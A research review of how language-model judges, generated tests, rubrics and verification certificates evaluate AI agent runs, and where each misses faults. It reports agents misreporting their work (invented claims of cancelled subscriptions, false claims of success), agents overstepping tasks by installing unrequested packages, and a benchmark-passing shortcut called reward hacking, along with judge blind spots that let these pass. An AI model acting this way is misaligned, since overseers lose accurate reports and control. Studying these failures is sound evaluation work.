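A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the candidates, which can be tested by showing it the same pair twice with the positions swapped. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports this test on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs, choosing whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on just one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on only 142 pairs, with a much weaker preference for the second position. But *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) states that models overwhelmingly prefer the first option. The direction evidently depends on the judge, so it needs to be measured for each one. The problem can also be severe with long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts after the swap on 55.6% of pairs in one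 dataset.

A judge can have only a small average preference for one position and still often change its verdict when the two answers swap places. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages a good answer in a controlled way and asks the judge to choose between the two versions, so the right choice is known without human labels. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the undamaged English answer 81.5% of the time. Its average preference for one position was only 7 percentage points, but it gave the same verdict in both orders on 63% of pairs. In Swahili, its accuracy was 66% and its consistency 48%.

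One test for length bias in a judge is to make the worse candidate longer. When KC did this by repeating sentences, the judge preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones, but these samples are small. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared 600 pairs of reasoning traces. It favoured the trace shown second, but length didn't explain its choices, since similar differences in length went with opposite results. For agents, the equivalent test would add redundant steps to a trajectory. KC's software can do this, but KC reports results only for text. On AppWorld, Advani found that judges gave more credit to longer sequences of actions, but those runs also differed in other ways.

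The evidence that judges favor their own model family is weaker still. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* lists this preference among the known biases of judges but doesn't measure it on trajectories. A proper test would have several models from different families attempt the same tasks, then have each model judge all the attempts. If a judge accepts more of its own family's wrong attempts than other judges do, and the gap is smaller for other families' attempts, that would point to bias. Comparing acceptance rates alone wouldn't be enough, because one family may produce better work.

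### Wrong tools and invented arguments

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested whether judges notice mistakes in tool calls. A script handled requests at a simulated support desk without errors. Mohammadi then planted one fault at a time in its runs, giving 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. Four of the six fault types left the reply to the customer unchanged. In one of these four, the agent fetched the order again instead of the refund policy. In another, it looked up the policy for an invented product code.

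A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. This looks like partial success, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often, because the two looked identical to it. Mohammadi therefore measures

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean versions flagged,

which is zero here.

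When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Seeing the steps wasn't enough by itself. In a later test, the model again saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to, and it caught 32 of 50 invented arguments and 6 of 50 wrong tools.

The judge that checked every step often missed invented claims in the agent's reply. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added such a claim, for example that it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the log. The judge caught only nine of these runs, and eight of the nine contained the same sentence about a voucher. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. The same judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, but only 6 of the 13 that occurred in 60 runs where the Qwen model ran the desk itself.

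### Defects that span several turns

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns, and people read the full transcripts. In one batch, the automated quality gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In another batch of 100 conversations, the gate caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed.

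The judge was moderately good at catching defects visible in a single turn, such as a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It rarely caught defects that show up only when turns are compared, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered, or an agent that loses track of which order "confirm my order" refers to after two questions about caffeine. If a customer mentions a dairy allergy halfway through, the judge has to compare that message with what is already in the cart.

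Much of the failure came from how the company used the judge. The judge's rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and half of the 30 recurring problems across all batches fell outside these criteria. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these, 114 described problems with confirmation or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The notes couldn't make a conversation fail, because the gate failed one only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

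Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing criteria and connecting them to the gate. This could produce many false alarms, because the judge suspected a bug in 57% of conversations. Two people who independently read a sample of 80 found defects in only 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). People miss defects too, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

### Judges compared with people and with programs

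Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected human labels for 931 trajectories of agents operating phone apps, 53% of them successful. They tested six judging methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest using their own simple method, which shows the judge up to 48 screenshots and the agent's actions. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels before discussing them.

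Judges also differed in the kind of error they made. Wang and colleagues examined trajectories that at least four of five methods misjudged. They found 30 false rejections and 18 false acceptances with GPT-5-mini, compared with 7 false rejections and 71 false acceptances with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The GPT judges often relied on the last screenshot and missed a success earlier in the run, while the Qwen judges accepted partial work or overlooked a condition such as finding the "nearest" car park.

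*AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025) compared model judges and rule-based checks with expert labels on web agent trajectories. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories each judge accepted were failures. Training data filtered with these judges would therefore include many failed trajectories. The rules had higher precision but recognised only 55.9% of the successful trajectories, so filtering with them would discard nearly half of the good data. One rule rejected a good answer because it didn't exactly match "Acadia National Park".

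Better judge design can apparently cut false positives a great deal. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks* summarises work at Microsoft on a judge that uses non-overlapping criteria and scores process and outcome separately. Its false-positive rate was near zero, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two earlier web judges.

Replacing a model judge with a program isn't always safer. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 programs to check office work, and every program gave the reference answer full marks. They then corrupted the most important number in each document for 38 of the tasks. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the total by at most 10.7%, because the error affected only one of many items in a weighted average.

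Their judge had different problems. It scored three identical copies of one output as 0, 0.125 and 0.175. For a financial memo, the software passed it only the text and tables, not the charts, yet the judge marked the criteria about the charts as met.

### How 98% agreement can hide a judge that finds nothing

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study coding agents that overstep their task, for instance by installing packages nobody asked for. To check their model judges, they had three people label each of 200 runs and used the majority label. On unnecessary changes to the environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human label 98% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was −0.01, which means the agreement was no better than chance.

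An agreement of 98% means four disagreements in 200 runs. Suppose people marked two runs as violations and the judge marked two different ones. Each side then calls 99% of runs clean, so chance agreement is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, and

κ = (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ −0.01.

This judge would agree with people on 98% of runs while finding none of the violations they found. A judge that called every run clean would agree with them on 99%.

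Do and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of violations, which pushes chance agreement close to 1. But if both published figures cover the same 200 runs, Claude also found none of the violations people had marked. With four disagreements, even one violation in common would have raised kappa above 0.3. The same reasoning applies to Gemini 3 Flash, their main judge, which had 92.5% agreement and a kappa of −0.01. Their finding that one agent made unnecessary changes to its environment in 53% of runs in one setting relies on this judge, so it needs confirming by other means. On the more common question of whether an agent had read the right files, Gemini's kappa was 0.85.

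A judge that detects faults can still be of little use when faults are rare. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 61% of all faulty runs and 33% of clean ones. If 50 runs in 1,000 were faulty, it would flag about 31 of them along with 314 clean runs, so only 9% of its flags would be right. The judge that checked every step raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, with the same mix of runs, only about 55% of its flags would be right.

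### Remedies and their price

**Swapping the order** means the judge reads each pair twice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie when the two verdicts conflict. For a judge like GPT-5.2 on the worst of the long-form datasets, that would make more than half of the pairs ties. Averaging the judge's scores over both orders avoids many of these ties. Some systems keep the order fixed, including the selector in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which does so in all three of its judge runs. The paper lists this as a known limitation.

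Having a model judge repeat the same reading may not help. Mohammadi's majority vote over three readings tripled the cost without a measurable improvement. Of the 42 invented claims that the vote missed, 32 were missed in all three readings.

**Hiding the narration** takes almost no compute, but its benefit in Advani's tests was small, and it can remove useful evidence. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini three screenshots per trajectory, adding the agent's reasoning raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8%, though it made no difference for Qwen. In customer service, the reply is part of the work, so a judge that can't see it will miss every invented promise. For a coding task like D's, hiding the closing summary seems sensible, because the patch and test output contain most of what the judge needs.

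**Using a different model family** for the judge should reduce any preference for a model's own work, but the new judge will make its own errors. On the mobile benchmark, changing the judge's model while keeping the same method shifted accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points. A second family also may not provide an independent check. Most GPT-based judges accepted 18 failed runs, and most Qwen-based judges accepted 17 of those same runs.

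**Correcting the estimated success rate** means rearranging the formula for expected reward, with t and f again the shares of correct and wrong attempts that pass. If a judge accepts a share a of all attempts, the true success rate is

p = (a − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of all attempts, including 90% of the successful ones (t = 0.9) and 30% of the failed ones (f = 0.3). The true success rate is then 50%. If f is 0.4 instead, the true rate is 40%, so a small error in f makes a big difference. Measuring t and f requires human labels, and Zhang and colleagues suggest about 200 for their agent. They apply the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to defect rates. If a gate catches a fifth of defects, raises no false alarms and reports defects in 10% of conversations, the true rate is 50%. Their gate reported no defects, and in that case the formula can't recover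 the true rate.

The error rates also need to be measured separately for each agent. In Advani's data, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. A judge that accepts confident claims of success would probably pass far more of the Qwen model's failures, so correcting both agents with the same f would make the Qwen model look better than it is. The correction also changes only the overall rate, not the scores of individual attempts, so a judge that ranks D above C will still do so.

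## Comparisons of signals on the same attempts

A judge that ranks D above C does less harm if another signal catches D, as the test suite does in the constructed case. Three studies apply different signals to the same pool of attempts to examine which selects best alone and how well they correct each other's errors.

### Tests and a judge, apart and together

Jain and colleagues had their 32-billion-parameter agent attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified 26 times and scored the patches with two verifiers. The first gives zero to any patch that passes fewer of the project's existing tests than the best patch does. Each remaining patch gets one point for every generated test it passes. Another 32-billion-parameter model, trained for this on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explores the repository and writes the generated tests. The second verifier is the 14-billion-parameter judge that returns the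 probability of YES.

| Signal | Best@26 |
|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 34.4% |
| Judge, patch only | 37.6% |
| Judge, trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 41.4% |
| Judge, patch and whole trajectory | 42.8% |
| Existing and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Judge and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Judge, existing and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Oracle | 64.4% |

Alone, the tests and the judge did about equally well, since 0.9 points is four or five tasks out of 500. Together they beat the tests alone by 7.3 points. A candidate's combined score is

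H = E + J, if J is among the n highest judge scores for the task,

and candidates outside the top n drop out. E is the test score, a whole number, and J is the judge's score, between 0 and 1. One extra passed test therefore outweighs any difference of opinion in the judge's scores. The judge can only break ties and exclude the candidates it likes least.

In the constructed case, suppose a pass on the test suite counts as one point and n is 2. The judge's top two are A and D, with combined scores of 1.9 and 0.8, so A is selected. If D's confident summary had earned it 0.95 from the judge, the judge alone would select D and the tests alone would still tie A with B, but the combined score would select A by 1.9 to 0.95. The method fails if the judge scores B above A, because both pass the tests.

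Ties like this are common. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. Jain and colleagues count a test t as distinguishing if

max Pass(p, t) over wrong patches ≠ max Pass(p, t) over correct patches,

where Pass is 1 if patch p passes the test and 0 otherwise. The two year-end tests in the constructed case don't distinguish, because B passes them as well as A. A test for 31 December 2030 would, because A and C pass it while B and D fail. Many generated tests passed even on the original code, so they never touched the bug. Many others failed on the reference patch, mostly because the tests themselves had bugs.

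Taken literally, the formula is strict. If three tests each pass a different wrong patch and reject the others, none counts as distinguishing, yet a correct patch scores 3 and each wrong one scores 1. The low rate still suggests that ten generated tests may contain only one or two useful ones.

Some tests make selection worse because they pass a wrong patch and fail every correct one. The test for the old error message would do this if C were the only correct candidate. Such tests are rare overall, but for a few tasks they made up as much as 10% of the generated tests. Excluding the patches the judge rates lowest probably reduces this harm. Without that exclusion, the combined result fell from 51.0% to 49.8%.

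The judge did much worse when it saw only the patch, although the patch is all that the benchmark grades. Jain and colleagues conclude that the judge relies on the agent's thoughts. In one example, the judge wrongly accepted a fix for the algebra library SymPy, and the passages that got most of its attention were the agent's own lists of what it had achieved. But the judge that saw the trajectory without the thoughts still reached 41.4%. Removing the thoughts therefore accounts for 1.4 points of the 5.2-point drop, a difference that may be noise. The rest presumably comes from removing the actions and their results, which a judge can't easily infer from the patch.

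The project's existing tests raised the judge's result by 4.6 points, and the generated tests added another 3.6. Replacing the trained test writer with tests from Agentless, an earlier system whose model writes tests without exploring the repository, gave 48.8%. Extra tests were a better use of effort than extra attempts. Five more attempts, for a total of 21, raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test writer raised it to 49.3%.

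The combination also works with a stronger agent. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports 42.2% for a single attempt, 59% with selection and 71.0% with an oracle over 16 attempts. Selection closed 58% of the gap to the oracle, compared with 55% for Jain and colleagues.

*LatentSift* reran both systems on fixed pools of 16 attempts, with one set of generated tests per task. DeepSWE's result held up at 59.26%. On the pool from Jain and colleagues' weaker agent, their own judge gave 46.56%, below the 49.4% they had reported for 16 attempts, while DeepSWE's judge gave 49.70%. In both systems, the judge first discards half the attempts, the tests narrow the field further, and the judge's scores decide among the rest. *LatentSift* also tried replacing the first cut with a rule that keeps the eight attempts with the fewest steps, which gave 47.60% on the weaker agent's pool and 58.39% on DeepSWE's.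 The judge's first cut was therefore hardly better than counting steps, so most of the judge's value probably lies in the final choice.

### Criteria written from the repository

A generated test must run without errors before it can be used to evaluate a patch. A written criterion doesn't have to run, but it must be specific enough for a judge to apply. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the pre-fix repository for up to 30 turns, with access to the code and existing tests but not the hidden tests or reference patch. It then writes 13 to 26 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. They cover whether the patch edits the right code and little else, meets the issue's requirements, avoids shortcuts such as weakening tests, and would behave properly when run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the criteria and the patch, but not the trajectory, and marks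 each criterion as met or not without running the patch. The patch's score is the weighted average of these marks.

Exploring the repository makes the criteria more precise. For one issue in a documentation tool, the criteria Sonnet wrote without repository access required a change to whichever file generates the HTML for keyboard shortcuts. The criteria it wrote with access included the class name KeyboardTransform and the file name transforms.py.

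The paper compares several signals on 16 attempts per task by each of two agents, again on SWE-bench Verified:

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| Similarity to the other 15 patches | 47.6% | 33.2% |
| Generated tests | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| Similarity to a patch by Sonnet | 49.6% | 35.0% |
| Patch classifier | 50.2% | 37.1% |
| Rubric | 54.2% | 40.6% |
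| Oracle | 65.6% | 51.4% |

The patch classifier uses GPT-5 to score each patch directly, with only the issue for context. The rubric beat it by 4.0 points (about 20 tasks) for one agent and 3.5 points (about 17 tasks) for the other. All the signals ranked in the same order for both agents, which makes it less likely that the differences are due to chance.

The generated tests did surprisingly badly, beating selection of the most typical patch by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, even though that method doesn't judge correctness at all. This may be partly because the comparison appears to score patches on the generated tests alone, without the existing project tests that helped Jain and colleagues so much. Adding rubric scores to test scores worked better than using either alone.

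Rubric scores agreed well with the hidden tests, with an AUC of 0.886 on the attempts by Qwen3-32B. From 100 tasks, the paper took patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, and had GPT-5 sort the objections. GPT-5 called 54% of them useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% included demands for one particular fix and objections that repeated another criterion. GPT-5 could see the reference patch and the tests, but because it had also graded the patches against the rubrics, it was judging its own objections, and people might divide them quite differently.

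One of the useful objections concerns the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when a user saved a figure containing a small inset plot with tight margins. The agent's patch stopped the crash by passing the layout code a size of zero for the inset. The hidden tests passed, but the layout code then ignored the inset, so the saved figure could come out wrong. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size.

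The same rubric also required the patch to set a particular variable before a particular call, which is only one way to fix the bug. Such criteria also lower the scores of good human work. The reference patches, written by the projects' own developers, averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics. The ranking doesn't change if every candidate loses the same points, but a sound, unusual fix such as C's rewrite could rank below a worse one that follows the expected approach.

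### Claims, required checks and certificates

A rubric judge still decides by reading. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, use models to decide what needs checking, run the checks and keep the evidence. Their method has four stages:

1. **Claims.** A model breaks the attempt down into claims and records which claims depend on which. From D it would extract "the bug is gone" and "all tests pass". A program links claims about past events to the logged tool calls, so they don't rest on the agent's word.
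2. **Required checks.** Another model lists the conditions that a correct result must meet. It sees the task and information about the starting state but not the attempt, so the agent can't shrink the task to "the provided tests pass". A critic model then looks for a wrong result that would meet every condition, or a correct one that would break a condition, and the list gets repaired if it finds one.
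3. **Evidence.** Models choose a way to check each condition, run it on a copy of the final environment and review the result. The log of the attempt can't by itself settle a condition about the final state.
4. **Certificate.** An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts, which from best to worst are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted. The certificate stores the verdict with the claims, checks and evidence, so somebody else can rerun the checks.

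"Supported" means every condition held but some of the evidence was limited. "Partial" means a check was impossible in the copied environment, and "unverified" usually means a check didn't finish. The verifier can refute a candidate only with conclusive evidence that it breaks a required condition.

In the constructed case, running next_day on 31 December 2030 would refute B and D. A and C would both be verified and would tie. If the list also included an advisory condition to leave error messages alone, A would rank above C.

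Sun and colleagues tested the method on 445 runs that Kwok and colleagues had released, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The release contained only recordings, so they replayed each run's commands to rebuild its final environment. In 50 tasks every run had passed and in three every run had failed, which leaves 36 mixed tasks where the choice matters. They compared certificates with the pairwise scoring of trajectories by Kwok and colleagues:

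| Signal | Model | Mixed tasks credited (of 36) | All tasks credited (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trajectory | GPT-5.6-Luna | 24 | 74 |
| Reading the trajectory | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| Certificate | GPT-5.6-Luna | 30 | 80 |
| Oracle | | 36 | 86 |

The six-task lead over the reading judge with the same model is partly because GPT-5.6-Luna doesn't expose token probabilities, so the judge had to use its written scores instead of expected scores calculated from those probabilities. The lead is about two tasks over the reading judge with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which does expose them.

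The scoring rule also favours certificates. If several candidates tie for first place, Sun and colleagues credit the task when any of them passes, but a real system has to submit just one. If two candidates tie and only one passes, the task earns full credit, even though a random choice between them would succeed half the time. A verifier that tied all five candidates on every task would score 36 out of 36.

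The paper doesn't report the number of ties, so 30 is an upper limit on the expected number of successful choices. If half the candidates in each tie passed, 12 ties would erase the lead over the judge using the same model, and four would erase the lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ties among candidates that all passed wouldn't lower the expected number.

How often certificates tie depends on the second part of the ranking, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, the candidate that breaks fewer advisory conditions ranks higher. An appendix instead ranks candidates by the share of their required conditions that were verified, which would probably leave fewer ties. The experiment seems to have used something like the appendix's rule, because the paper's account of the failed tasks describes the ranking separating candidates that were all unverified.

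Sun and colleagues attribute their lead to clearer separation between candidates. With GPT-5.6-Luna, 139 of the reading judge's 180 scores on the mixed tasks fell between 0.45 and 0.55. This clustering is limited evidence for their explanation, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores are averages of pairwise preferences, averaging also pulls them towards the middle.

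In two of the six misses, the verifier accepted a failed candidate because it had checked the result against data that the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only passing candidate because it read the instructions too literally. It rejected one of these candidates for importing Python's built-in sys module when the task named only three other packages. In the last two, the verifier couldn't run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image-segmentation model that was missing from its sandbox.

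A stronger model avoided some mistakes of this kind. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and return the fifth. GPT-5.6-Luna checked a wrong answer against the agent's own faulty ranking and marked it as verified. GPT-5.6-Terra, the stronger model, returned "partial" in the same roles. But both models accepted a database recovery after checking it only against the agent's own repaired database, and both refuted the import of sys.

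The same verifier can send its findings to an agent while it works. With this feedback, an agent passed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, though runs took about ten times as long. Because the agent made new attempts, the result measures the combined effect of the feedback and the extra work.

### Benchmark tests as the standard of truth

All three studies count a choice as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. In the constructed case, A and B would therefore count as correct. A perfect judge would rate A and C equally, choose between them at random, and be marked right half the time. Selection by a generated test suite with the same blind spot as the benchmark's would always give A or B and score 100%. The rule rewards signals that resemble the benchmark's tests and penalises a judge for rejecting a bad patch that passes them.

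Sun and colleagues found a real case in which the verifier correctly refuted a candidate that the benchmark had passed, although doing so could only lose the verifier credit. The task was to write a fast routine that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. The candidate used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a matrix, with entries ranging from about 0.5 to more than 10²³ in magnitude, for which the shortcut returned a wrong eigenvector but NumPy's standard routine worked. The benchmark missed the error because its two correctness tests reuse the same random seed, so they check only one matrix of each size, and its speed test discards the answers.

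Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. Careless numerical work seems an equally good description, although the agent kept the shortcut after seeing a similar test fail. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the fixes as version 2.1. Sun and colleagues used version 2.1, which still had this gap in its tests.

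In Jain and colleagues' work, the signal may be linked more directly to the grade. Their verifier runs the project's existing tests, and the pass-to-pass tests that help grade a patch are also existing project tests. If the two sets overlap, some of the 4.6-point gain from existing tests comes from selecting patches with the same tests that grade them. Using these tests is reasonable because a developer would have them too, but the same gain might not appear under an independent standard.

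This bias works against rubrics, so it can't explain why they beat generated tests. Their true lead could be larger than the measured one, depending on how many of the flaws they flag in passing patches are real.

### The model behind each signal

None of the studies changes only the kind of signal. Jain and colleagues' test writer has more than twice as many parameters as their judge. The rubric uses two strong models and access to the repository, while the patch classifier uses one model without access. When Sonnet wrote its rubrics without the repository, the result fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder and 4.0 for Qwen3-32B. That left the rubric still ahead of the classifier for Qwen3-Coder (52.8% against 50.2%) but slightly behind it for Qwen3-32B (36.6% against 37.1%). Sun and colleagues use the same model for both signals, but a certificate takes tens of minutes per attempt and a pairwise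 comparison takes seconds.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of signal. On the Qwen3-Coder attempts, rubrics written by the strongest models reached about 54%. Rubrics written by Qwen3-Coder itself reached about 45% and those by Qwen3-32B about 43%, both below the 47.6% from picking the most typical patch. Qwen3-32B's result was lower partly because it produced a usable rubric for only 74.6% of tasks. The 11-point range between rubric writers is about twice the difference between Sonnet's rubrics and Sonnet's tests. The model that grades the patches matters less, as replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini only lowered the result from 54.2% to 52.6%.

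Judges vary just as much. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three judges on the same eight attempts per task, all from an agent that solves 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. The judge from Jain and colleagues raised the solve rate to 59.4%, one from OpenHands raised it to 59.6%, and *SWE-World*'s own judge raised it to 68.2%. The *SWE-World* judge predicts a test report for each patch before scoring it, without running any code. It is the same size as the OpenHands judge, at 32 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain its higher score. Familiarity with the agent might explain it, since a judge does better with agents like those in its training data.

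The comparisons therefore don't show whether tests or judges are better. Tests led by 0.9 points in one study and trailed a plain patch classifier by 1.2 and 3.5 points in another, and a different judge could have reversed any of these results. The evidence for combining them is stronger. Jain and colleagues measured a large gain from it, DeepSWE's selection repeated that gain with another agent, and the rubric study found the same pattern with a different kind of judge. A model's continuous score allows finer distinctions than a count of passed tests, as Shum and colleagues point out, and running the code can expose a bug that a judge overlooked.

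### Evidence outside software

All of these pools come from coding and command-line tasks, where a program can rebuild the final state and test it repeatedly. A refund or a conversation with a customer is harder to rerun. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares signals on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. A judge gave the same verdict on a repeated reading 98.2% of the time, but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Either the judge or the benchmark could be wrong when they disagree, since the benchmark's database check passes runs that break company policy and judges tend to accept agents' claims of success.

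Treating either signal as the truth would decide the comparison in that signal's favor. A fair test of selection in customer service would need people to label the pool of attempts, as experts did for web agents in AgentRewardBench.

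## How much information scores, summaries and traces carry

Choosing among finished attempts requires only a ranking. To write a better attempt or learn from earlier ones, a model also needs information about what went wrong, and signals differ greatly in how much of it they provide.

### The information in a pass or fail

Information theory measures a result by how hard it was to predict. If an attempt passes with probability p, its pass-or-fail result carries on average

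H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, a quantity called the binary entropy. The last column below gives the chance that eight attempts at the same task all get the same result.

| Success rate | Bits per result | Chance that eight results are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information on average. At a 1% success rate, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99% of results are expected failures that carry about 0.014 bits each.

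The last column matters for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. At a 5% success rate, about two in three groups of eight have identical rewards. Eight failures suggest that the task is hard, but GRPO can't use this information because all eight attempts score the same.

Entropy also counts unpredictability that has nothing to do with correctness. Take the verifier from the section on verifiable outcomes that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If half the attempts are correct, its verdict has an entropy of 0.99 bits, but the verdict gives only

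H(0.45) − ½H(0.8) − ½H(0.1) ≈ 0.40 bits

of information about whether the attempt is correct. The constructed test suite's verdict has a full bit of entropy but gives no information about correctness, because the suite accepts correct and wrong candidates equally often. Similarly, a judge's 20-level score could carry up to 4.3 bits, and most of them could be noise.

### One bit per episode

Schulman (2025) argues in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* that the usual kind of reinforcement learning absorbs about one bit from each attempt, or episode, however long it is. The usual kind is a policy gradient method, such as GRPO. Its update from one attempt is

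G = S × Adv,

where Adv is the advantage and S is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that trajectory more likely. S may have billions of entries, but it depends only on the model and the trajectory. Everything the update contains about which behaviour the task rewards has to come through Adv. In symbols, with R for the unknown reward function and I for mutual information,

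I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv).

If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits per attempt, so two values carry at most one bit. Supervised learning gets about one bit from every token, so when attempts are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousandth as much information per token.

Schulman's experiments fit this argument. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provides at most about 320,000 bits, one per attempt. LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, should have room for that even in its smallest form, which has 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It did match full training, but it could also have done so if the model needed only a small adjustment for some other reason, so the match doesn't prove that the one-bit limit is the cause.

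For agents, a pass or fail result carries much less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that a leading model solves half the time. A single attempt can take more than a million output tokens, so a pass or fail can give less than one bit per million tokens.

The argument has limits, some of which Schulman points out. It applies only to policy gradients with a single reward at the end. An algorithm that trains the model to predict what the environment returns could learn far more from the same attempt. One bit is also a maximum, and a model that never succeeds gets no information from the reward.

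The number of bits in a signal doesn't measure how useful they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. Its proposed explanation is that most of the bits in ordinary pretraining concern the prediction of incidental text, while the few bits in a reward all concern the task. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 strategies that a model already uses occasionally, but not to teach it a language, which would explain why reinforcement learning works only on models that are already strong.

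The same essay describes it as puzzling that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning provides a training signal on every token. Schulman's inequality partly explains this. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information about the task is which attempts the filter kept, and that is again at most one bit per attempt.

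### What a summary can and cannot add

A summary computed from a trace can't contain more information about the run than the trace does. This is the data-processing inequality. If X is some fact about the run, such as the cause of a failure, T is the trace and S is a summary computed from T, then

I(X; S) ≤ I(X; T).

D's full log shows which line the agent edited and which dates still come out wrong. The summary "two tests failed" omits both facts, and no later processing of the summary can recover them.

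The inequality applies only to what someone computes from the trace. Running a hidden test or rerunning a patch on a new date adds new evidence. A model that writes a summary may add general knowledge, such as how a particular library handles leap years, which can help the reader but isn't information about this run.

A summary can still be easier to use than a trace, because a trace may be longer than a model can read at once, and the decisive line may be among thousands of irrelevant ones. How much a reader gets out of a trace therefore has to be measured.

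### Feedback for a model that writes the next version

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, measured how much information scores, summaries and traces carry, using a coding agent that improves harnesses. In their main test, the model GPT-OSS-120B receives labelled examples one at a time and then classifies new ones, for instance by choosing which of 215 criminal charges fits a case description. The harness decides which examples to store and show the model. Claude Opus 4.6, the proposer, reads the records of earlier harnesses and writes new ones, and a program measures their accuracy. The proposer writes two harnesses in each of 20 rounds, which gives 40 candidates.

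Lee and colleagues varied what the proposer could read. They also ran a control in which the proposer wrote independent variations on the starting programs, with no information about how earlier variations had performed.

| Feedback to the proposer | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent proposals) | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
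| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With traces, the median candidate beat the best candidate from every other row. The scores seem to have barely helped the proposer, since it did about as well without them. From a score of 35%, it can tell that a harness is bad but not whether the harness stored the wrong examples, retrieved them badly or cut them off. Model-written summaries of the traces didn't provide that information. Lee and colleagues suggest that the summaries may even do harm by leaving out useful details, although the 2.6-point drop in best accuracy is too small to establish that.

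Lee and colleagues used the traces only to propose new harnesses, and picked the final one by its accuracy on the examples used during the search. The experiment therefore supports giving traces to whatever writes the next version, but it doesn't test whether traces help in choosing between finished versions. Each row also appears to come from a single search in which later candidates build on earlier ones, so one lucky early find could raise all the scores in that row. The gain did carry over to new examples, where the chosen harness reached 48.6% and the best hand-designed one 40.9%.

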